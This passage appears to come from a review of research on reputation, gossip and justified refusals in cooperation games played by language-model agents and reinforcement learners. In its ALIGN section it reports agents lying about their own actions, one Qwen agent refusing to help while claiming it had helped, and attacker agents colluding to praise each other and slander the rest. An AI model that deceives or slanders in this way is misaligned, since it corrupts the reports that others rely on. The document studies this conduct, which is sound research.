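Zhu and colleagues ran this game with eight models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. In one variation, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0, with or without an agreed meaning (1 for approval, 0 for a warning). In another, donors could also report on themselves and were free to lie. The table shows how often agents helped, with the share of honest self-reports in the last column.

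| Model | No gossip | Gossip | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | Gossip and self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
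| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% | 90% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and six of the eight never helped without it. Several models also responded to incentives much as theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues show that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value each round at least c/b (here 20%) as much as the one before. DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped when that value was 10%, helped 80% of the time at 50% and always helped at 99%. Theory predicts no help when agents know the game will end after 36 rounds, but GPT-4o Mini still helped 96% of the time, so its high scores are weaker evidence about reputation than those of the other models.

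Zhu and colleagues conclude, on modest evidence, that binary signals cannot fully replace open-ended gossip. Four of the eight models did worse with signals of agreed meaning than with gossip, but none of the drops is much larger than its standard error. The other four did at least as well. Removing the agreed meaning did far more harm, with o4-mini falling from 99% to 20%. These results suggest that a good or bad label can carry enough information in this game if agents agree on what it means.

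Cooperation collapsed in Llama, Kimi and Qwen when donors reported their own actions, even though recipients could still contradict a lying donor. Self-reports were therefore more damaging than the overall conclusion that ALIGN still promotes cooperation in most models might suggest. Llama's agents helped 15% of the time and reported honestly 15% of the time, as one would expect if they always claimed to have helped. One Qwen agent refused to help and claimed that it had, reasoning that others would not know which of two conflicting reports to believe.

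Zhu and colleagues also introduced attackers. When one agent always refused to help and never posted anything, the others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In a harder test, two colluding agents always refused, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Some ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted invented criticism. Because no pair meets twice in this game, an agent's own experience mainly helps it identify dishonest reporters. For example, if an attacker falsely claims that agent C refused to help it, C knows that the attacker lied.

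Both kinds of attacker were fairly easy to catch, because they refused everyone and each victim could report it. The test did not include an agent that usually helps but occasionally slanders a partner to excuse a refusal. Ordinary agents also made false reports when no attacker was present. One Qwen agent claimed that a donor had refused to help when it had just helped, and urged others to withhold help from that donor.

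The theory behind ALIGN offers little protection against a false report. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can work by using a strategy in which recipients report every refusal and donors permanently refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing. If someone falsely reports X once, C refuses X, X reports C, and others then refuse C too. Bad reputations spread as they do under image scoring, except that nobody can recover. Recipients also have no positive reason to report honestly under this strategy, because their reports do not affect their own payoffs. Odouard and Price found the same lack of incentive in their first model.

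The language models did not have to follow that strategy, and their high cooperation suggests that many didn't. But the experiments do not establish whether the models excused justified refusals. Zhu and colleagues measured reputation by subtracting an agent's refusals from its acts of help, so C loses reputation for refusing to help a known cheat.

Each result also comes from only five runs, and some varied widely. The standard error of Qwen's 69% is 24 percentage points. The agents received hints on game-theoretic reasoning. Without the hints, Llama's cooperation fell from 94% to 58%, while Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. In a version with five agents where both partners chose at once, Llama's agents helped only 17% of the time, even with gossip. But in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek's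 reasoning model. Zhu and colleagues note that the models may have learned human ideas about praise and blame in training, so agents that haven't learned them might not understand gossip in the same way.

### When agents can choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) with no public log. Each agent keeps its own opinion of every other agent it knows, as a short description and a score from −1 to 1. After meeting another agent or hearing gossip about it, an agent updates its opinion and decides whether to stay connected to that agent. An agent that hears gossip also rates its credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip turned out to be doubtful.

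The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Half had instructions to be self-interested and half to be altruistic, whereas all of ALIGN's agents were self-interested. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving program, and traded as investors and trustees. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
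|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two other models gave similar results, with 95% cooperation under the full system and 10% or 25% without it. Removing gossip made little difference, while in ALIGN gossip was essential for most models. Ren and colleagues' agents probably needed gossip less because they could meet again and choose their partners, so they could learn from experience and drop bad ones. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and left defectors isolated. Leaving a partner also avoids part of the problem of justified refusal, because once C leaves A, it doesn't have to refuse A in each new encounter.

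Relying on direct experience gives slanderers less influence, but newcomers and agents with few contacts still depend on what others tell them. Weighting gossip by the gossiper's reputation resembles the rule that worked for Nakamaru and Kawata, and both are vulnerable to lies from well-liked agents. Ren and colleagues did not test this weighting against attackers. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so colluders who praised one another would have been hard to detect.

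## How people and language models judge a refusal to help

The gossip experiments with ALIGN left open whether language models excuse justified refusals. Researchers had already studied how people judge them.

### A player who always refused

Image scoring and standing are hard to tell apart in an ordinary experiment, because both lead donors to help the helpful and refuse cheats. They differ over someone who refused to help a cheat. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) therefore formed 23 groups, each with six ordinary players and a cheat whom they had secretly told to refuse every request. Donors who met the cheat had good reason to refuse, so the other players would later refuse those donors more often only if they judged by image scoring.

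*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that players refused donors who had refused the seventh player almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. The donors seem to have expected this, since they refused other people less often after refusing the seventh player. That would have been pointless if their partners had judged by standing.

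Players in 12 of the groups learned whom each donor had faced, while those in the other 11 learned only what each donor had done. This made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had watched all the earlier encounters. The same review suggests that people prefer scoring because it still works when some encounters are unknown. Someone who has helped far more often than refused still looks good if a few encounters are missing, whereas judging a single refusal by standing may require knowing about a long chain of earlier encounters. That could explain a habit people bring from daily life, but no encounters were missing in the experiment.

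Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether people consider the recipient at all. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) cites work in which people mostly judged by the donor's action alone, and other work in which they used information about the recipient even when it cost something to obtain. The second result suggests that people value the information, but does not show what they conclude from it.

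### Neither good nor bad

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani asked people about those conclusions directly in three experiments, each with 200 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. In one story, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, someone asks a neighbor for personal advice. The third describes an anonymous giving game in which the recipient has donated in either all or none of their last five turns as donor. Every participant rated the donor in four cases: helping a good recipient, helping a bad one, refusing a good one and refusing a bad one. In each case they gave three ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how reliable the donor was, so totals ran from 3 to 15, with 9 as neutral. The medians below are derived from the published regression results.

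| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly 9, the neutral rating, in all three experiments. The ratings had a single peak, so the neutral median did not come from a split between people who excused the refusal and people who condemned it. In the night-shift story, for instance, the middle half of the ratings ran from 9 to 11.

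These ratings conflict less with the 2001 experiment than they seem to. In the giving game, which most closely resembles that experiment, a justified refusal was rated only one point above an unjustified one and two points below helping. A donor who compared recipients by such ratings would often prefer someone who had never refused anybody.

Participants knew nothing about the donor beforehand, so a neutral rating could mean that they had no opinion or that they were leaving the donor's reputation as it was. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, separated the two by giving some donors a good or bad reputation at the start. They collected 1,850 responses, about 100 for each of 18 scenes. A reputation could be good, neutral or bad. Helping raised the donor's reputation by one level unless it was already good.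 Refusing to help a bad recipient left it unchanged, and any other refusal lowered it by one level unless it was already bad. In one scene, a well-liked worker had plenty of time but declined to cover a shift for an unhelpful colleague, and participants continued to rate her as good.

With only two levels, this would be the assessment rule of L1, one of the leading eight. The Staying rule that Sasaki and colleagues proposed also leaves the label unchanged after a justified refusal, but it does not raise it for helping a bad recipient, which people gave credit for.

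The middle level, neutral, gives punishers some protection. If an observer who doesn't know that A is a cheat sees C refuse to help A, C drops only from good to neutral, and anyone willing to help neutral agents will still help C. In simulations where b was three times c, donors who helped both good and neutral recipients took over, and nearly all requests succeeded. But when 5% of attempts to help failed, instead of 2%, and new strategies appeared half as often, the population settled on a strange rule of helping only neutral recipients, and about a third of requests succeeded. The simulations assumed a shared record without assessment errors, so they did not test whether this protection holds when observers disagree.

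The participants in both scenario studies were mainly Japanese adults, who rated characters in stories and gave up nothing themselves. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki acknowledge that the results may not hold elsewhere. The general pattern agrees with the evidence on costly punishment in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, where people gained reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing free riders. If C refuses to help A, it may therefore keep its good reputation among people who know about A, but refusing is unlikely to earn it one.

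### Extracting a norm from a language model

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, put similar questions to 21 language models. In each prompt, they named a donor and a recipient, and told the model whether it had previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor had helped. They then asked for its new opinion of the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". Five wordings, nine contexts and 240 ordered pairs of names gave 10,800 versions of each of the four cases (good or bad recipient, help or refusal), or 43,200 prompts per model.

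To turn the answers into a norm, Pires and colleagues counted "good" as 1, "neutral" as one half and "bad" as 0, discarded any other answer, and averaged the scores for each case. This gave four approval rates, for helping good recipients, refusing good recipients, helping bad recipients and refusing bad recipients. Image scoring would give 100% for helping and 0% for refusing, whatever the recipient's reputation. Stern judging would give 100% for helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, and 0% for the other two cases. The prompts leave out the donor's own reputation, so they cannot be used to detect a third-order rule such as L1.

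The models largely agreed about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 approved of helping them in practically every prompt, and 20 approved of at most 25% of refusals to help them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, an old, small model, which approved of 85% of such refusals. The models disagreed more about bad recipients. Fifteen approved of helping them in more than 95% of prompts, but approval rates for refusing them ranged from 1% to 84%. The table shows a selection of the results.

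| Model | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 0% | 72% | 51% | None clearly |
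| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 62% | Simple standing |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring toward simple standing. The Llama and Gemma families changed in other ways. Even two Claude models released within months of each other differed widely, so results for one version don't reliably predict results for the next.

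Grok 2 approved of about half of all justified refusals, but unlike the Japanese participants, it was not neutral about them. The prompts asked for "good" or "bad", and Pires and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer instead of sampling one, so the split came mainly from differences between the stories. Across all the models, approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40% lower when the story named a concrete need and what the helper would give up than when it mentioned only help in general. Changing the gender or region that the names suggested moved approval rates by up to almost 10%. On average, the models were more lenient toward a woman who refused a man than toward a man who refused a woman, so an observer built on such a model would keep misjudging the same agents.

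Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, often declined to judge, mostly when the question was about a refusal or the story did not state the cost and benefit of helping. Pires and colleagues discarded those answers, so the norms they extracted make the models look more decisive than they were. A reputation system could instead keep the old label when a model declines to judge, which is roughly what people do after a justified refusal.

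### How much cooperation the verdicts would support

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who all adopt one model's verdicts. Each agent always helps, never helps or discriminates by reputation, and agents tend to copy those who earn more. The cooperation index is the long-run chance that a donor helps. With a shared record, b equal to five times c, and a 1% rate for each kind of error, the index is about 0.96 when the model's verdicts are close to stern judging, 0.75 when they are close to simple standing, 0.51 for image scoring and 0.24 for shunning.

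Simple standing scores well below the 94% calculated earlier for a population of only discriminators. Agents here can change strategy, so unconditional helpers can probably drift in and let defectors spread. Most models lie between image scoring and simple standing, at indices of 0.5 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the maximum. GPT-4o does worse than its position near simple standing suggests, because it excuses a fifth of all refusals of good recipients.

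Under the two-part stability test with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent does better to refuse a bad recipient only if the model's approval of helping one exceeds its approval of refusing one by less than 20 percentage points. By the published averages, only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 meet both this condition and the one for good recipients. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the gap is 82 points, so an agent under its judgment would do best to help every bad recipient. Grok 2 misses the limit by about two points but still supports high cooperation in the simulations, which suggests that missing it narrowly does little harm to cooperation.

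The ranking reverses when each agent keeps its own opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then produces almost no cooperation because, under stern judging, agents who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor who helps or refuses that recipient. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm mostly ignores the recipient, so it supports a moderate amount of help with or without a shared record.

The simulations probably exaggerate how badly models whose judgments are close to simple standing would do when opinions are private. Every agent watches every encounter, but the equations assume that observers form independent opinions of agents who share a strategy. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that when everyone watches the same action, observers using simple standing agree more often than this assumption implies. Agents who all consulted a single model and gave it the same facts would agree even more often.

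### What instructions change

Pires and colleagues also repeated the test with four of the models, adding one of four sentences to the prompts. The sentences asked the model to imagine being in the donor's position (empathizing), to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did (universalizing), to consider whether its verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged a lack of it (signaling), or to remember that its verdict could influence others and that the goal was to maximize cooperation (motivation). The next table gives the approval rates, first for helping a bad recipient and then for refusing one.

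| Added sentence | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% and 70% | 100% and 53% |
| Empathizing | 61% and 68% | 100% and 84% |
| Universalizing | 47% and 43% | 100% and 47% |
| Signaling | 64% and 30% | 100% and 37% |
| Motivation | 87% and 44% | 100% and 48% |

Telling the models to maximize cooperation moved all four toward image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient went from 8 points below its approval of refusing one to 43 points above. Its verdicts passed the stability test with a shared record before the instruction but failed it afterward. The model responded to the instruction by favoring help, but cooperation in a population with cheats also depends on approving of some refusals. The same shift could be an improvement when opinions are private, because norms near image scoring hold up best under that condition.

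The empathizing sentence worked best for Phi-4, cutting the gap from 47 points to 16, which is enough to pass the test. But the same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping good recipients from 85% to 43%, and the universalizing sentence lowered it to 2%. None of the sentences changed Qwen 2.5 7B's judgments much. A designer would have to test an instruction on the exact model that will judge.

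### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges

None of these sentences explained that refusing can be legitimate. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues did explain this to the more capable models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to judge one member of a group of three for either contributing to a common pool or withholding a contribution. The models saw all three members' reputations and answered each question 50 times, with 1 if the action was acceptable and 0 if it was not.

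When Wei and colleagues gave both models only the game and the reputations, the models came close to image scoring, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals almost regardless of reputation. The researchers then tried two kinds of background information. One was a summary of what the leading eight have in common, including that a good agent may refuse a bad recipient. The other was a statement that the assessment rule should sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that refusing can be acceptable for that purpose.

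Either version made the models less likely to approve of helping bad members and more likely to approve of refusing them, especially when both other members were bad. When only one was bad, the models excused a good member's refusal less than half the time. Stable cooperation in groups depends on excusing refusals in that situation, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect a group from free riders.

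One possible reason for the models' reluctance is that withholding a contribution from a group with one bad member also harms the innocent member. The wording may also have affected their answers. Wei and colleagues labeled the actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as voluntarily shouldering a burden for a shared outcome and asked whether the action was acceptable, not whether the agent deserved a good reputation. The results therefore do not show that the trend toward simple standing in Pires and colleagues' pairwise test had reversed.

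Newer models have since replaced both. The test needs only 600 short answers per model for each version of the prompt, so developers could repeat it with every release.

### From judging to acting

All of this concerns assessment rules, which don't always imply an action rule. A model that judges by simple standing approves of C whether C helps A or refuses, so we can't infer from its judgment what it would do in C's place.

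*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open-weight models act in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. Each model received the stranger's recent choices and a score from −5 to +5, which rose by one for each act of cooperation and fell by one for each refusal. In half the rounds, the model was also told that its own choice would go on a public record.

| Type of model | Extra cooperation with high scorers, compared with low scorers | Extra cooperation when the choice was public |
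|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | 53 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Two instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly | 37 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

Both types clearly took reputation into account. However, the models could not tell C from A, because the score was an image score and the history listed a stranger's choices but not its earlier partners. Adding each earlier partner's score to the history would show whether the models treat C and A differently.

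When Llama 3.1 8B acted as a judge in Pires and colleagues' study, it condemned practically every refusal, even of bad recipients. When it played repeated games in Jung and colleagues' study, it cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Its judgments and actions may be consistent, since an agent that judges every refusal to be bad has a reason never to refuse. Or the model may just be compliant, as Jung and colleagues believe. The two studies used different games, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

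A reasoning model gave clearer evidence that payoffs can override norms. In a repeated game with a known number of rounds, Qwen3-8B calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability p, it would earn an average of 3p by cooperating and 4p + 1 by defecting. Defecting scores higher for any p, and the model defected. Its calculation ignored how the partner might react in later rounds. When the older Qwen 2.5 7B only had to judge, it condemned 99% of refusals to help good recipients. These are different models, but the contrast illustrates how a model could approve of helping in principle and still refuse when its own score is at stake.

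A model's actions also depend on how the prompt is worded. Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best choice in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, but the same reminder did not widen the gap for Llama.

A researcher could test how well a model's verdicts predict its actions by giving it the same encounter twice, first as an observer and then as a donor with something to lose, and counting how often it does what it approved. Until someone has measured this for a particular model, its verdicts are weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

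### When people and agents judge by different rules

Suppose people and AI agents share one record of actions and all agree that A is bad. If C, which has a good reputation, refuses to help A, people leave C's reputation unchanged, but agents that judge by image scoring mark C as bad.

Whether C should have refused depends on how its possible future donors will judge it. Suppose a share s of them use image scoring and the rest follow the human rule. With b = 5 and c = 1, C saves 1 by refusing and loses 5s on average, so refusing is worthwhile only if s is below 20%. If the rest used stern judging instead, they would condemn C for helping A, and the limit would rise to 60%.

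An agent that doesn't know who will judge it can safely help the recipient. People rated donors who helped a bad recipient almost as highly as those who helped a good one, and most of the models that Pires and colleagues tested approved of such help nearly every time. A mixed population of such people and models would therefore reward agents for helping bad recipients, even if many of its members also accepted justified refusals.

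If C refuses anyway, the disagreement can spread. An AI agent that uses image scoring later refuses to help C. People lower that agent's reputation because it refused an agent they consider good, while other image scorers lower it because they mark down anyone who refuses. All the observers have read the same log correctly but apply different rules, so every justified refusal can start a new disagreement, and comparing facts will not resolve it. Observers would have to accept one another's verdicts or adopt a common rule.

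This problem doesn't arise in the simulations by Pires and colleagues, because they assume that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgments. If people relied on AI assistants in this way, whatever rule the assistants used might replace the human one. If people used different assistants, those who had once agreed might begin to disagree. Pires and colleagues leave that case to later work.

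C could try to explain why it refused to help A. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, points out that punishers may lose reputation when others do not understand that they meant to punish. An explanation could prevent that loss among people who believe that A deserved the punishment. It would not help with an observer that uses image scoring, because that observer already knows A's reputation and ignores it.

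## Agents that learn to act under a reputation rule

Language models learn ideas about praise and blame from human text before they play a donation game. Other agents start without such ideas and learn only from their payoffs, through reinforcement learning. They try actions, estimate how much reward each one brings, and gradually favor those with higher estimates. Once everyone else follows a stable norm, an agent has a reason to follow it too, but a reinforcement learner still has to discover that reason from its own payoffs.

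### Why a justified refusal is hard to learn

Suppose C is a learner and meets A, a known cheat. C gets 0 if it refuses to help and −1 if it helps. The payoffs are the same with B, which has always helped, so C's immediate rewards favor refusing both. The two refusals lead to different results only later, when D looks up C's label and decides whether to help C. C must then connect D's help to its earlier action, even though the observer's verdict in between brought no reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls this the influence attribution problem.

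A learner can easily settle on always refusing or always helping instead. If the others ignore reputations, a good label brings no benefit and refusing everyone is best. If nearly everyone is labelled good, helping everyone is almost as profitable as discriminating. In the earlier example with 2% errors, unconditional helpers lost only 0.04 per pair of turns under simple standing and 0.22 under stern judging. A learner may not detect such small differences amid the randomness of its own exploration.

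*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) shortens the delay by having each recipient credit whatever it receives to its own last action as a donor. If C refuses A and D then helps C, C's estimate of the value of refusing bad recipients moves a tenth of the way toward 5.

### Learners that stopped helping

In an early experiment, learning agents often failed to cooperate even under a good norm. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had ten agents play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners while a central party labelled them by stern judging. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation. When b was ten times c, cooperation reached only about 40%. When b was five times c, stern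 judging did hardly better than a rule that labels everyone bad, although evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation in such a group.

Refusing everyone is also an equilibrium under stern judging, and the learners usually settled on it. As calculated earlier, when b is five times c, an agent gains from keeping a good reputation only if more than about a fifth of its partners discriminate. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore replaced some learners with fixed discriminators. Cooperation rose suddenly once discriminators made up 20% of the population. In a group of ten, two discriminators are 22% of a learner's possible partners and one is 11%, so the result fits the calculation. The learners also became discriminators themselves instead of helping everyone.

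The fixed discriminators also settled what the labels meant. To a learner, "good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0. Under stern judging, a population can cooperate fully with the labels reversed. If everyone helps agents labelled 0 and refuses those labelled 1, every donor gets a 0 and everyone receives help. This reversal fails under simple standing, because a donor that helps an agent labelled 0 gets a 1.

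This ambiguity limited another remedy, which added to each agent's reward the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. Cooperation rose to at most 75%, partly because some agents helped those labelled 1 and others helped those labelled 0. Combining the added reward with only 5% fixed discriminators raised cooperation to at least 90%.

### Stable norms and the path to them

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* works out when cooperation is stable for learners that value future rewards. Let γ be the value an agent places on a reward in the next encounter, relative to the same reward now, and let q be the chance that its next partner can see its label. An agent that helps a good recipient loses c now. In the next encounter, a partner that sees the agent's label gives it b only if the label is good, while a partner that cannot see the label gives it b regardless. Helping is therefore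 better if γqb > c. If b = 5, c = 1 and everyone can see the label (q = 1), γ must exceed 0.2.

The paper derives this condition for image scoring, but only for agents that always refuse bad recipients and learn whether to help good ones. These agents are never tempted to help a bad recipient, and that temptation makes image scoring unstable. The result for the leading eight does not have this restriction. When labels are always visible, all eight are stable if γ exceeds c/b.

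The agents in the 2021 experiment had a γ of 0.99, far above that threshold, and still failed. Stability means only that learners will keep cooperating once they have learned to do so. In the 2026 simulations, however, agents that began by refusing everyone reached each of the eight strategies. Chance variation in agents' experience can push them out of mutual refusal. The paper shows this in a one-off stag hunt, where agents escaped sooner if they updated their estimates from smaller batches of encounters. Batch size may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

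Cooperation among learners is not always evidence that a reputation rule works. The same paper finds that in a one-off donation game without reputations, learners with optimistic starting estimates can keep helping because they explore too little. With b = 5 and c = 1, this can happen when they choose at random in fewer than 55% of their decisions. A researcher can check for this by making the labels uninformative, as Anastassacos and colleagues did with the rule that labels everyone bad.

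### Learning across two groups

Smit and Santos study a population split into a 90% majority and a 10% minority. Agents can treat the two groups differently, and observers can judge encounters within a group by one rule and encounters between groups by another. They measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

If the majority refuses everyone, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members. A minority agent meets a member of its own group in only one encounter out of ten, so with b = 5 a good reputation brings it 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost of helping. The majority can cooperate without the minority, because a good reputation brings its members 4.5 on average.

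The most cooperative and fair norms use simple standing or stern judging both within and between groups, though not necessarily the same rule for each. Even image scoring can sustain high cooperation between groups if one of these two rules applies within them, but using image scoring within groups destroys cooperation.

Smit and Santos replaced this analysis with 50 Q-learners and found that fewer norms worked, even when b was ten times c. Some norms that should have been stable produced less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern judging and its close variants lost very little of either, and they conclude that learners need a strict rule. One likely reason is that stern judging gives clearer feedback. With b = 5 and c = 1, a learner that helps a bad recipient loses 6 under stern judging but only 1 under simple standing.

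When b was lower, even stern judging often failed unless some agents began with estimates that favored discriminating. Stern judging still did better here than in the 2021 experiment, possibly because these agents credited help directly to the action that had earned it.

### Learning how to judge

In all these experiments, the agents were given the assessment rule. Anastassacos and colleagues also let agents learn how to judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both players, but it received no reward for labelling them accurately. On their own, the agents learned to refuse to cooperate with anyone, and the labels became meaningless. Making half the population fixed discriminators and adding the reward for self-play raised cooperation to 80%.

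In about three quarters of cases, these agents settled on image scoring, so they learned to cooperate but not to excuse justified refusals. Anastassacos and colleagues call this outcome stable. Under the two-part stability test, however, an agent could still gain by helping bad recipients as well as good ones, though the learners may not have discovered this.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) make reputation part of the reward in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent one neural network that chooses actions and another that rates neighbors from 0 to 1. The rating network learns from how neighbors' later behavior affects its own agent's payoff, and it is penalized when its ratings differ from those of other raters.

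In the main experiments, 400 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbors. In the usual setting, 60% of an agent's payoff always counts toward its training reward, and the other 40% is multiplied by its reputation. Suppose mutual help gives each agent 1 and exploiting a helper gives the defector 1.3. A defector with four helpful neighbors then gets a payoff of 5.2, and a helper gets 4. If the defector's reputation is 0 and the helper's is 1, their training rewards are 3.12 and 4, so helping gives the higher reward.

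*The Reciprocity Gradient* objects that by making an agent's reward depend on its reputation, LR2 assumes what it sets out to show, that a good reputation is worth having. It also reports that LR2's published code by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff, instead of scaling the payoff as the LR2 paper describes. A developer who controls every agent could train them this way, but an owner who cares only about payoffs has no reason to.

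Ren and colleagues also tested fixed assessment rules. The table shows how often agents cooperated as the payoff for exploiting a helper rose.

| Rule | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2, learned ratings | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

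LR2 barely beats image scoring, and simple standing does better than both when the temptation to defect is strong. LR2 reached 92% to 98% when reputation counted for half the reward, but the fixed rules might also improve at that setting. LR2's learned ratings also resemble image scoring, with defectors rated near 0 and cooperators much higher.

Agents had little opportunity to learn anything subtler in this game because each chose one action for all four neighbors, so C could not refuse A while helping B. That may also explain why stern judging failed, since an agent with both good and bad neighbors breaks the rule whatever it does.

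LR2 also depends on nearly all agents using reputation. At the lowest temptation, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of agents ignored reputation, and when 30% ignored it, cooperation fell to zero.

### The reciprocity gradient

The method in *The Reciprocity Gradient* needs no added reward. Instead of waiting to see what its actions eventually bring, the agent builds a model of how others act and judge, then calculates how its own behavior affects its reward through them. A donor can give any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1. The agent repeats these steps:

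1. It plays a batch of games with the real population and records who met whom, how much each donor gave and what rating followed.
2. For every other agent, it fits two small neural networks to this record. One predicts how much that agent gives, and the other predicts how it rates donors.
3. It freezes these models and replays the recorded sequence of meetings. The models stand in for the other agents, while its own current policy chooses its actions.
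4. It adds up its reward in the replay and calculates how a small change in each parameter of its policy would change that total.
5. It adjusts the parameters to increase the reward, repeats the replay, and eventually returns to the real population for new data.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus. In the simplest case, where C's gift affects one later donor, the change in C's reward for each extra unit of help is

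−c + b × (change in the rating per unit of help) × (change in the later donor's help per unit of rating).

A full calculation adds up every such path, including those through several agents' reputations. It requires smooth rules, so the paper replaces the jumps between good and bad with gradual curves.

The next table applies these curves to a donor that currently gives half the maximum. It uses the paper's values of b = 10 and c = 1, and assumes that a 0.1 increase in rating makes the later donor give 0.01 more.

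| Recipient's reputation | Effect of more help on C's reward, stern judging | Effect of more help on C's reward, simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| 0.1 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

According to the calculation, C has an incentive under both rules to give more to good recipients and less to bad ones. The incentive to refuse bad recipients is over three times as strong under stern judging, because helping them also lowers C's rating.

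### Results against simple standing and stern judging

In the main tests, one learner played with two fixed agents. The baselines were three standard methods, DPG, DDPG and TD3, which estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards and do not trace effects through other agents. The table shows the learner's payoff as a share of the full-cooperation payoff when reputations start near the level that each norm normally produces.

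| What the agent learns | The others' norm | Reciprocity gradient | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Simple standing | 91% | 33–36% |
| Actions | Stern judging | 87% | 46–49% |
| Actions and ratings | Simple standing | 93% | 6–12% |
| Actions and ratings | Stern judging | 81% | 7–26% |

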